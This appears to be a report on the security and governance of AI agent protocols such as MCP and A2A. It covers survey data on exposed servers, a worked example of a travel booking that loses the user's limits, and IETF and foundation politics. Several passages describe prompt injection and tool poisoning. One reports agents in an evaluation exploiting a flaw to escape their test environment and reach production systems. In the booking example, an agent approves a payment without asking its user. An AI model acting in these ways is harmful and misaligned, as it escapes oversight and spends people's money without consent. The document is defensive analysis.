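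Open registration was also a nuisance to run. In August 2025 the maintainers explained on the Model Context Protocol blog that each installation of a client creates its own record, so one person with a Windows computer and a Mac counts as two clients, and an administrator might find thousands of entries for a single application. An authorization server had no safe way to notify a client that its ID had expired, and anyone could flood the database with registrations. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the method also placed a heavy burden on MCP server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly.

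The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the November 2025 version made a newer method, Client ID Metadata Documents, a SHOULD and reduced Dynamic Client Registration to MAY. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets out the newer method:

1. The assistant's developer publishes a short file at an HTTPS address. The file lists the assistant's name, its permitted return addresses and the file's own address.
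2. The assistant opens the login page and gives the file's address as its client ID.
3. The authorization server fetches the file. It checks that the address in the file matches the ID exactly and that the requested return address is on the list. It may also refuse domains it does not trust.
4. Ana sees the assistant's name and approves, and the login continues as before.

Nobody has to store a registration or decide when it expires, and every copy of the assistant can use the same ID at any authorization server that accepts the method. Parecki (2025), who helped write the change, described the principle as "If you trust example.com, you trust the client." An attacker can still publish a file under Claude Desktop's name, but only at a domain the attacker controls, and the authorization server can block that domain or warn about it. The maintainers acknowledged that a server can also restrict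 return addresses to trusted domains under the older method. An authorization server that accepts every domain therefore gains little protection from the change.

Desktop programs remain a problem because they usually receive the code at a local address on the user's computer, where no domain or certificate shows which program is listening. A malicious program can give the real assistant's ID and wait for the code at the same kind of address. The maintainers suggested that the assistant's developer could sign a statement vouching for each copy, and that operating systems might one day do so, but neither protection was ready.

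The newer method also creates a risk, because the authorization server fetches files from addresses that strangers supply, and an attacker may supply an address inside the server's own network. The method's standard, like OAuth 2.1, is unfinished. Parecki and Smith (2026) published another IETF draft of it, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, on 6 July 2026.

The change broke nothing immediately, because clients and servers could fall back to Dynamic Client Registration. But an authorization server that still accepts registrations this way can receive false ones, even if every legitimate client uses the newer method. Servers that kept SSL 3 to support old browsers had a similar weakness.

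### What researchers found on live servers

By then, many servers already existed. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub and in Smithery, a catalogue of MCP servers. Bucknall and colleagues report that the same research identified more than 70,000 potential servers, and that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. AI coding tools contributed to this speed. Stein detected their help in 62% of the new servers of February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

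The risk from unprotected servers also grew. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months, judging by downloads. A stranger who reaches an unprotected server can therefore often make changes as well as read data.

Stein counted published programs, many of which people run only on their own computers. Zhou and colleagues looked for remote servers that were running. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for equipment connected to the internet, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent MCP's opening message to each candidate and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. A manual check of 100 of these found one mistake.

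| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and addresses. The company had intended it only for internal use, as in Schiller's warning about closed networks. The researchers could not detect servers on private networks and may have missed others behind firewalls, so the 40.55% figure applies only to publicly reachable servers.

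To test the OAuth servers, Zhou and colleagues needed to register their own client with each one, so they considered only the 1,118 that advertised Dynamic Client Registration. They excluded duplicates, servers that failed to connect, 316 that companies had restricted to their own staff or customers, and a few others, which left 119. The researchers logged in to these with their own accounts, recorded the traffic, and repeated requests with altered details to see whether the server would reject them. They confirmed each flaw by hand and stopped before taking over anyone's account.

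| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone could register any return address | 114 (95.8%) |
| Login worked without PKCE or with its weak "plain" method | 81 (68.1%) |
| The approval page did not show the return address | 72 (60.5%) |
| Login accepted a return address that differed from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| Login accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| A code worked a second time | 6 (5.0%) |

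All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had at least one of the two registration flaws, shown in the first and fifth rows. This percentage is not an estimate for MCP servers in general. The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey, all offered the method under test, and the servers that companies had restricted may have been better protected.

The most common flaw is closely tied to the purpose of open registration, which is to accept unknown clients. The authorization server can't know in advance which of their return addresses are legitimate, though an attacker still has to persuade someone to click a link and approve the request. The result is therefore stronger evidence against open registration than against the 114 operators. Even so, seven of the nine entries that the researchers obtained in a public vulnerability database concerned this flaw.

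The PKCE failures are harder to excuse, since MCP had required clients to use PKCE from the first version with authorization. Legitimate clients work equally well with a server that doesn't check for it, so the operator gets no complaints. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers built only what clients need to connect. They also note that MCP went from no authentication requirements to a fairly complete OAuth framework in about a year, which left developers little time to catch up.

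### The dispute over local servers

None of these rules cover servers that run on the user's own computer. The November 2025 version did call for clients to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running one, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). In April 2026 a dispute began over what happens when an application starts a local server.

The application's configuration contains the command that starts each local server. Developers usually build on MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), which pass this command to the operating system without checking what it does. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run any program on the machine running the application. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in MCP's design. The company's researchers ran commands on six live services.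 They found several ways to reach the configuration: some products let visitors edit it through a web page, and in the code editor Windsurf a prompt injection could change it without any click from the user.

OX Security asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, but Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic's position is that MCP assumes the configuration is trustworthy, and the developer of the host application is responsible for keeping it so. The Model Context Protocol security policy takes a similar position on the server itself, stating that it "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy also states that the stdio transport is not a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can do).

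Anthropic's position is reasonable for an application whose owner writes the configuration. Starting programs is the purpose of this transport, and an SDK has no way to determine which programs the owner should run. But OX Security listed ten products whose developers had let outsiders influence the command, and it marked only three of them as patched. A check in the SDKs could have protected the others without waiting for each developer to notice the problem. OX Security's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable installations deserves more caution, because it measures possible exposure rather than attacks and the company sells a product that detects this pattern.

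The two sides also disagreed about how much work a repair would take. OX Security proposed, among other things, manifest-only execution, in which a client would start only verified servers that have a published description and would refuse any other command. OX Security said this single change would instantly protect every product built on the SDKs. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it would have stopped every existing local server from starting in the usual way. Each server's author would have had to publish a description, and each client's developer would have had to enforce the rule. The number of people who would have to act grows with every new server, so the same repair would have taken much less work when MCP was released in November 2024.

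### July 2026: no sessions, and a policy for removing features

The next version, dated July 2026, did break existing software, mainly to make it easier to run a server across many machines. Until then, a client and server opened each connection with a handshake, and a remote server could issue a session number for the client to repeat in every later request. An operator with several machines had to send each client back to the machine that held its session record, or share the records among all of them. The new version removed both the handshake and the sessions. Each request now carries the information the server needs to process it, so any machine can answer.

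A server can still keep information between requests. In Jaiswal's example, an online shop's server returns a basket number, which the AI model includes in its next call. But developers who relied on sessions have to rewrite that part of their servers, and a client that supports only the new version can't use a server that requires the old handshake. If a connection fails during a reply, the client now has to send the whole request again. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* describes this as the first MCP revision to ship breaking changes.

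The changes to authorization were less disruptive. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and finds no fundamentally new concepts. For example, clients may no longer reuse credentials issued by one authorization server at another. Clients also MUST check the identity that an authorization server gives in its reply, which defends against the mix-up attack. But authorization servers only SHOULD give their identity, and if a server neither promises to send it nor sends it, the client skips the check. The maintainers expect to turn this SHOULD into a MUST in a later version, which gives operators time to prepare.

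Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also announces that Dynamic Client Registration is deprecated and introduces MCP's first policy for removing features from the specification. Each feature is now Active, Deprecated or Removed. At least twelve months must pass between deprecation and removal, and a public list shows which features are awaiting removal. Dynamic Client Registration therefore can't be removed before 28 July 2027, and until then new clients can still use it with authorization servers that lack the newer method. Server operators now have a date to plan around, which users of SSL 2 and RC4 lacked for years.

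The final text of the Model Context Protocol specification reads "Authorization is **OPTIONAL** for MCP implementations," although a week before the release, Jaiswal's guide to the candidate text had stated that OAuth 2.1 would become a requirement. Developers who add authorization to a remote server SHOULD follow the OAuth rules. Local servers SHOULD NOT follow them, and instead take their credentials from the computer they run on. Many of the detailed rules are strict, but they apply only to developers who add authorization. An operator who left one of the 3,233 open servers without a login would still comply with this part of the new version.

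There is a case for making authorization optional, since a server that offers weather forecasts to everyone has no account to protect and a login would only inconvenience its users. But the same rule also lets a server that holds a company's customer records operate without authorization.

Anthropic itself was not ready to use the new version everywhere on the day it came out. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), it promised that support would reach its Claude products "soon". It also reported more than 400 million SDK downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, but gave no figure for servers that had moved to the new version. Download counts do not show which version a running server uses.

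The July 2026 version makes the move easier to measure from outside, since every server that follows it MUST answer a request for the list of versions it supports. Researchers repeating the survey by Zhou and colleagues will have to send this request as well as the old handshake, because the handshake alone would miss every server that has switched completely.

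## What a protocol can require of an agent's behaviour

Researchers sent MCP servers login requests without PKCE and found from the replies that many failed to enforce it. TLS is equally easy to test, because its specification states what each side must send, and either side can check the other's messages and end the connection. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an agent spends someone's money sensibly.

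Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish between changing an agent, for instance by training it, and building shared systems outside it that shape its dealings with others. They compare the first to driving lessons and the second to traffic lights. Protocols are the second kind. The table shows how far each of six protections could be checked from outside the agent.

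| Protection | Current rule | What another party could test |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Signing an A2A Agent Card is a MAY, checking the signature a SHOULD | Whether the signature matches a known key |
| Limits on delegated authority | A2A leaves them to implementers | Whether a request stays within a named action or sum |
| Human approval | A SHOULD in MCP; an A2A task can pause for it | Whether the approval carries the user's signature, if a protocol defines one |
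| Logs | A2A gives each task an identifier | Whether two companies' records match |
| Revocation | A2A leaves it to implementers | Whether a credential is still valid |
| Stopping a task | A2A defines a cancel request, which can fail | Whether the agent replies that it has stopped |

### How a booking loses its limits

Suppose Ana asks a travel agent, in this case a program, to book a refundable flight and a hotel in Lisbon. She sets a limit of €900 in total and wants to approve each payment. The travel agent passes the flight to an agent that the airline runs, a handover much like one that Rosenberg and Jennings (2026), in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, describe in a draft submitted to the IETF. Ana's limits can disappear at four points:

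1. Ana logs in to the airline and lets the travel agent make bookings. The airline offers no scope with a price limit, so the €900 exists only in her message to the travel agent.
2. The travel agent writes its own request to the airline's agent and leaves out the word "refundable".
3. The airline's agent checks the travel agent's access token, which is valid for any booking on Ana's account.
4. The airline's agent asks for confirmation, and the travel agent's model answers yes without asking Ana.

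The airline then sells Ana a non-refundable ticket for €950. Every connection used TLS, every credential was valid, and no attacker took part.

### Proof of identity

The travel agent needs to know that it has reached the airline before it hands over the booking. A2A requires the airline to make an Agent Card available, usually at a fixed address on its website, but signing the card is optional. A signature covers exact characters. Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, so the airline puts the card into a standard form before signing it with a private key. The travel agent fetches the public key, puts the card into the same form and checks the signature.

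A fraudster can also sign a card in the airline's name, using a key from the fraudster's own website. The signature helps only if the travel agent knows which keys belong to the airline. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source project AGNTCY, makes this point about the signed "badges" that the project issues to agents. Checking a badge establishes who issued it, but whoever checks it must still decide whether to trust that issuer.

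The airline's agent also has to identify its caller. A2A servers MUST authenticate every incoming request according to the requirements they declare in their card. But declaring requirements is optional, so an agent that declares none has little to enforce. The card format also still has fields for OAuth's implicit and password grants, which A2A marks as deprecated. The IETF had ruled against both grants three months before Google released the protocol.

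Two IETF working groups are developing more general methods. Web Bot Auth is working on a way for automated programs to sign their web requests, so that a website can recognise whose program is calling. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) covers the credentials that running programs show each other. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), from a meeting in Vienna that July, record that the people who proposed an IETF group on agent communication planned to reuse both. One participant, Naveed Ihsanullah, objected that such credentials identify a program while it runs, but not the person or company that answers for it afterwards.

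Chan and colleagues call the missing link between an agent and its owner identity binding, and compare it to a car's number plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only when needed, such as for legal action. They acknowledge that a leak would expose users and that some people, such as whistleblowers, have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Of the six protections, proof of identity is the most like TLS, because a signature is either valid or not. But it would not have saved Ana any money, since both agents were genuine.

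### Limits on delegated authority

In A2A, an agent's card can state which permissions each of its skills requires, but a request doesn't name a skill. The airline's agent has to infer the task from the travel agent's ordinary text, so a program that enforces rules has nothing definite to check against them. Rules are easier to enforce in MCP because every call names a tool, so an administrator can allow a tool that searches for flights and block one that buys tickets.

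AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the caller declares its intended action and what that action will affect. The declaration could only narrow what the caller is already allowed to do, because otherwise a dishonest agent could gain authority by claiming it. Nobody has registered such an extension yet. AGNTCY also proposes a credential that covers one action within one task and expires when the task ends. Its own service does not yet issue such credentials.

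A booking may also pass through more than two agents. Reddy, Sarker and Yao (2026), in *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements*, set out what a protocol would need in that case:

- Each agent passes on no more authority than it received.
- Every agent can find out who originally authorised the task.
- Every agent can verify cryptographically that the chain of permissions leads back to that authorisation.
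- An agent's authority comes from the original permission, not from what an intermediate agent may do on its own account.

The last requirement matters because the airline's agent can probably sell any ticket at any price, but it has to act within Ana's permission rather than its own. These requirements are for a future protocol and come from an individual draft that was due to expire on 23 November 2026.

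Even a protocol that met all four might not protect Ana's budget. If the travel agent gives the airline's agent and the hotel's agent a limit of €900 each, neither limit exceeds the one Ana set, but together they can spend €1,800. The travel agent has to divide her budget between them in advance, or some system has to keep a running total of their spending.

Authority doesn't always shrink along the chain, either. Justin Richer pointed out in Vienna that when a narrower task is passed on, it often requires broader rights within that task. To book one seat, for example, the airline's agent has to change seating records that Ana isn't allowed to change. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote the IETF's rule on pervasive monitoring, worried that the authorization information was very complicated and that nobody had shown how to handle it safely.

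Some limits are also hard to express. A server can compare a price with €900, but it can't reliably decide whether a flight is "convenient". Rosenberg and Jennings leave open how a user could restrict an agent whose possible tasks nobody has listed in advance.

AGNTCY supports its case for narrower credentials with a cybersecurity evaluation by OpenAI. Agents told to solve a benchmark exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped their closed test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY blames the incident on tying authority to the agent instead of the task. This is weak support, because narrower credentials would have restricted only what the agents could do with access they had been given, and an agent that breaks in through an unknown flaw doesn't need permission.

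### Human approval

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, advises that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call. Applications SHOULD also ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user what a call will send. The July 2026 revision left the advice on denying calls at SHOULD, as it was in the November 2025 version. A MUST would be hard to enforce, since the server can't detect whether anyone read the prompt. It would also rule out agents that work unattended. In addition, people who must approve hundreds of calls soon stop reading them.

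MCP servers used to handle waiting for a person awkwardly, often by keeping a connection open. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that in the July 2026 version, the server ends its reply with a request for input, and the client asks the user, then resends the original request with the answer.

A2A has a task state for this purpose. The airline's agent pauses the booking and states what authorization it needs. The travel agent may then pause its own task, which passes the question on to Ana. But it may also ask another agent or supply the authorization itself, so A2A permits the fourth failure in Ana's booking. The working draft of the next version prohibits agents from treating the pause itself as permission, and from assuming that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task.

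Reddy and colleagues would require an agent's request for approval to include the proposed action and its possible consequences. The user could approve, deny or approve with changes. If nobody answered in time, the agent would halt that part of the task.

Rosenberg and Jennings want confirmation to happen outside the AI model. Ordinary code would show Ana the flight, price and refund terms, take her answer, and put the same values into the booking. They call this a "100% guarantee" that the system does what the user wants. Correct code would guarantee that the airline receives the values it showed Ana, but not that she read them. If the airline has its own agent, that agent also has to verify that the answer came from Ana and not from the travel agent's model. Rosenberg and Jennings think this will require cryptographic proof.

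A company can introduce some of this without waiting for a standard. Chan and colleagues describe "oversight layers", which detect when an agent's action needs review and let a person or another program reject it. These help even if few others adopt them, whereas an agent's ID is useful only to parties that recognise it. Oversight layers therefore avoid the problem that held back DNSSEC, which gave early adopters little benefit.

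### Logs, revocation and stopping a task

When Ana disputes the ticket, somebody has to reconstruct what happened. A2A gives each task an identifier and can group related tasks under a second identifier, so the travel company and the airline can match their records. Software developers already attach similar identifiers to messages within a company, but Brian Trammell observed in Vienna that this works only in closed environments. A protocol can require the identifier, but an outsider can't easily check whether the airline kept a complete log.

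The identifiers need protection, because a stranger who learns one might use it to read or cancel the booking. A2A requires servers to check the caller's authorization on every task operation. The proposal for MCP's optional Tasks extension, which supports long-running work, contained a similar MUST. The security company Mindgard found that the published specification never included it, so a developer who followed only the specification could miss the rule.

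Ana may also want to withdraw her permission. The airline can stop accepting the travel agent's token, but agents further along the chain may hold credentials of their own. Reddy and colleagues call for a way to check that a credential is valid when it is used and to signal that it has been revoked. A2A does not define how long an approval lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY's service checks its rules at every call, so an administrator's change can take effect at the next call, but only where an operator has installed the service. Pamela Dingle told the Vienna meeting that starting a session is easy and revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available.

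Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* includes a cancel request among its standard operations, but the receiving agent can answer that the task is not cancellable. A presentation in Vienna gave the harder example of asking a travel agent to "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The travel agent can do this if it opened a separate task for each booking. If it gave both bookings to one agent as a single task, cancelling that task may cancel the flight too.

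An agent may reply that a task has stopped while agents further along are still working on it, and stopping the task doesn't refund a ticket. Chan and colleagues therefore list rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, as a separate kind of infrastructure. Whether Ana gets her €950 back depends on the airline's refund system and terms.

### Prompt injection and misleading tools

All these protections govern what one program sends to another, but prompt injection exploits how the receiving model interprets the text. Rosenberg and Jennings describe a malicious customer who sends an instruction through the travel agent to the airline's agent, hoping to misuse the airline agent's access. The customer can also trick the travel agent into writing the instruction itself, so that the attack comes from an authenticated partner.

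They call such attacks "notoriously difficult to prevent" and want protocols to help with diagnosis, logging and attribution. Protocols can also limit the damage. If the airline's agent has a token that works only for the customer it is serving, an injected instruction can't make the agent use that token to change another passenger's booking.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an attacker can also put instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads when deciding which tool to use. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. MCP has two strict rules related to this problem, but nobody can test compliance with them as they would for TLS. Clients MUST consider a tool's annotations, which are optional labels about its behaviour, untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but a client's messages don't show whether it does this. Servers MUST also "sanitize tool outputs",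 but no specification defines which sentences are clean, and one such as "Call this number to change your flight" may be helpful advice or part of a fraud.

Prompt injection works on current products, as OX Security's test of the code editor Windsurf showed. Bucknall and colleagues write that understanding of models' robustness is still limited.

Even an accurate measurement of a model's resistance would be a poor basis for a MUST. If a model resists 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The 99% figure would also apply only to the model and attacks tested.

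A tool can also harm its user without manipulating the model. In 2025 someone published an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, a service that sends email. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the server gained users' trust over 15 versions before its publisher secretly added code that copied their emails to an outside server. Encryption and a valid login would not have helped, since the program had legitimate access to the emails. Checking the publisher's identity could have revealed that the publisher wasn't Postmark, but a genuine company can also release malicious code. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong in the early versions and would have had to examine every release to catch the change.

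The official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, is an obvious place for such reviews. When its maintainers opened a preview in September 2025, they relied on community moderation and postponed code scanning and defences against tool poisoning to later versions. This let them open the catalogue sooner but left more of the checking to users. Under the MCP specification, users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access". People who installed the fake Postmark server had agreed to let it send their email but had no practical way to know about the hidden copies.

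Certificates from independent reviewers could help, though Chan and colleagues warn that some properties may be impossible to verify. Reviewers can also fail to do their job. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

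### Should a protocol address behaviour at all?

The draft charter for the proposed IETF group put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. A practical argument for this is that the IETF can specify messages but not what a model does with them. Suresh Krishnan, one of the group's proponents, also expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent is authorised to do and how to communicate that policy.

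Altanai Bisht objected to leaving the subject out entirely. According to the IETF minutes, Bisht wanted a protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls and synthetic media, but did not expect it to solve the problem of deepfakes. Most of those who gave an opinion at the meeting thought the draft's scope was wrong, though their reasons varied.

Bisht's proposal is compatible with the practical case for exclusion. A working group could require every request to carry the task's identifier, the calling agent's signature and proof of who authorised the task, without defining good behaviour. The airline could then refuse a booking request that lacked any of these, just as a browser can refuse a connection without TLS.

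Such signals would help less against a dishonest agent, which can sign a false account of what it is doing. They would also create the kind of metadata that, since 2014, the IETF has asked designers to minimise. A record that helps the airline trace a fraudulent booking also shows where Ana travels and which companies' agents act for her, so the designers would have to decide who may read it and for how long.

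## Who decides what agent protocols require

Signed requests and proof of authorization become requirements only if somebody with authority over a protocol adopts them. For MCP, few people have that authority, and two of them have the last word. Those two would decide, for example, whether to change the July 2026 version, which leaves authorization optional, so that any remote server holding private data MUST require a login. The IETF would put a similar proposal to a working group open to anyone and then to the IESG, where a single Area Director could hold it up. But the IETF doesn't control MCP, and it spent much of 2026 deciding whether to write agent protocols of its own.

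### How the IETF chooses its leaders

IETF working groups decide by rough consensus rather than by vote. David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, summed up the attitude in 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." A group's chairs judge whether most participants agree and whether the group has dealt with the objections. They may ask people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. The group can adopt a proposal over objections it has answered, so an ordinary participant has no veto.

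Bucknall and colleagues explain that the IETF draws a Nominating Committee of ten people at random each year. The committee fills the IETF's senior posts, which are the seats on the IESG, the IAB and the board of the company that handles the IETF's administration. One way to qualify for the draw is to attend three of the last five IETF meetings. A company whose staff make up a tenth of the pool can expect about one of the ten seats.

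Most leaders chosen by the IETF's Nominating Committee serve two-year terms. Twenty qualified participants can petition to remove one sooner. The IETF then forms a Recall Committee the same way it forms the Nominating Committee, and three-quarters of the Recall Committee's members must agree to the removal. An Area Director who approved insecure protocols, or who blocked sound ones out of habit, could therefore lose the post early or be denied a second term.

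Everyone takes part in the IETF as an individual, but some employers pay people to work on its standards full time, and contributors from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols. Critics call this corporate capture. One analysis found that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft RFCs from 2010 to 2019, although a prolific author's draft still has to get past the working group and the IESG.

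Critics also complain of "confrontational working practices" that exclude non-profit organisations. This criticism matters for safety because such organisations often speak for ordinary users. Bucknall and colleagues describe the IETF as a small, unrepresentative group, numbering in the thousands, responsible for infrastructure used by billions.

### Eight companies and two maintainers

In December 2025, Anthropic founded the AAIF with OpenAI, Google and other companies, and donated MCP to it. Companies and universities join the AAIF at one of four levels, and members that pay more have more say. The highest level, platinum, has eight members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter allows no more than eight, and the same companies have held the places since the launch.

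Bucknall and colleagues compared the AAIF's charter with those of two other Linux Foundation funds, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and the PyTorch Foundation. The CNCF hosts Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a toolkit for building AI models.

| Who gets seats on the governing board | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
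| Platinum members | One each, for at most eight members | One each | One each |
| Gold members | One for the whole level | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Two committee chairs and two elected developers | One associate member and one technical representative |

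Platinum companies therefore appoint eight of the AAIF board's nine members. The board controls the budget and reviews new projects. Only platinum members have seats on the separate Technical Committee, which oversees best practices and the foundation's technical vision. The CNCF also has a board for organisations that use its software but don't sell it. The AAIF has no equivalent, so a hospital that runs agents has no reserved place in the foundation's leadership.

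During a three-year "startup period", any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new rules or policies, a higher cap on platinum members, and the admission of more projects. Bucknall and colleagues identify these members as Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, and found no such period in the other two funds. A company could probably use the veto to block an AAIF policy requiring every hosted protocol to pass an independent security review. It could not use the veto to block a login requirement in MCP, because the veto does not cover the protocol's wording.

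The project's own maintainers decide the wording of MCP, and their hierarchy stayed in place after the donation. Six core maintainers make the technical decisions. Two lead maintainers rank above them, with "ultimate authority over MCP's direction and governance", and hold their posts for life unless they choose to leave. All of them work for the eight platinum companies. The developer who wants a login requirement can propose it publicly, but needs the core maintainers' support, and the lead maintainers can overrule them.

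The MCP community has no procedure for removing a lead maintainer. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, so any reform that would weaken their position has to start with them. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer without a fixed term, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Kubernetes contributors elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms.

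The AAIF's committees provide little outside check on MCP's maintainers, because some of them sit on those committees. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the Technical Committee, and a core maintainer is its co-chair. Another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the governing board.

### The case for a small group

A few people with clear authority can impose a protection that a large group would argue about for years. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power may help MCP's security, or even be necessary for it. The IETF's record gives this argument some support. Its HTTP group couldn't agree to require encryption in HTTP/2, and OAuth 2.1 has been a draft since March 2020. MCP's maintainers added authorization four months after the protocol's release, and eight months later recommended a better way to register clients. In July 2026 they removed sessions, even though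 this broke existing software.

Speed helps security only when the people in charge want the protection. The same maintainers left authorization optional in July 2026, and Anthropic refused OX Security's request for a check on local servers. There were defensible reasons for both decisions, but developers who disagreed could not replace the people who made them.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that lead maintainers could abuse this power by favouring their employers' AI models, blocking features that would help competitors, or leaving out a security measure that their employers dislike, though they do not accuse anyone of doing so. They also note that the AAIF's charter has no policy on conflicts of interest. The CNCF's charter lists neutrality as a core value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions.

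The AAIF's startup period is the only part of the current structure with an end date, although defenders of the structure could argue that control will loosen once MCP's growth slows. MCP is open source, so unhappy contributors can copy it and start a rival, as defenders could also point out. That threat is weak because many of the companies that might back a rival already support MCP through the AAIF. It also doesn't help people who don't contribute to MCP but whose bank or employer uses it.

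Political scientists ask separately whether a decision serves people, whether those people had a say in it, and whether the process was open and accountable. Vivien Schmidt, whose work Bucknall and colleagues apply to MCP, argues that a poor process can discredit even a good result. For example, a competitor might resist a login requirement chosen by two maintainers, even if it were an excellent rule, because the competitor suspects that it suits the maintainers' employers.

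### The IETF's attempt to enter

IETF participants began organising their own work on agents in late 2025. Jonathan Rosenberg helped run a side meeting at that November's gathering in Montreal, and an article on the IETF website links to a sample charter for it. Under a proposed charter that Raggett (2026) circulated on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list in January, the work was expected to build on existing protocols such as A2A.

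In March, IETF participants met in Shenzhen to discuss the competing efforts. The aim was to coordinate them, not to form a working group (Internet Society, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, 2026). *AI Protocols* (Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) proposed four subjects there: calling services, a session protocol for agents, "Human in the Loop", and access tokens with limited powers. The last two closely match Ana's wish to approve each payment and cap her spending.

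By the Vienna meeting on 23 July, the plan had changed. The chairs' IETF slides describe the scope of the proposed group, agentproto, as "the agent session + framework". The session protocol would keep the voice, text and file transfers of one interaction together, even if it lasted for days or involved several agents. The framework would explain how to combine the protocol with the work of other groups. Authorization was now left to the OAuth group, although one of six example interactions still included a pause for it.

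The Vienna meeting was a "birds of a feather" session (BoF), which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* defines as an initial discussion of a topic. The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions, six of which are shown here. The IETF's draft minutes give the results for all eight.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
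| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The votes were not binding. Participants wanted a group but disagreed about its task. Some wanted to cut the framework, while others wanted a smaller set of basic functions or more attention to misuse. The central term, "agent", was also in dispute. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) had defined an AI agent as "an autonomous, adaptive intelligent software system" that uses AI models to complete a task, but Mike Blanche still found the word very unclear.

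The last two rows of the table are a bad sign for the proposal, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build the result. The presenters came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, and none came from the companies with platinum seats at the AAIF. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on an IETF session layer when they already handled sessions and context at scale. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP was about to remove its sessions.

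To get round this, Ted Hardie suggested that the group define how context moves between agents that belong to different organisations, which the people behind MCP and A2A might see as an addition to their protocols, not a replacement. When Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has an identifier that links related work, Brian Trammell replied that the group could define precisely what such an identifier means. There was some interest from MCP too. Dapeng Liu reported that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the draft charter.

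Even a successful group would have had no authority over the AAIF. The chairs told the meeting that agentproto could refer to MCP and A2A and coordinate with them but "cannot direct" their work. The session ended with plans for a new mailing list and a revised scope.

### A narrower group gets through

A second proposal, DAWN, for a way to find agents and learn what they offer, also met resistance in Vienna, two days before the agentproto session. Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the IETF's 2003 security guidelines, asked whether DAWN was meant to answer questions such as who on the internet can translate French into English. He thought searching the whole internet was implausible. Rosenberg called it unsolvable and wanted to limit the work to a single organisation.

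The draft also left trust out of scope. Usama Sardar objected that a search across the internet would also turn up malicious agents. Jari Arkko proposed avoiding this by starting with a directory run by a party the searcher already trusts. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, Éric Vyncke, the responsible Area Director, was unsure whether the IETF would form a group, but hoped to have one ready by November.

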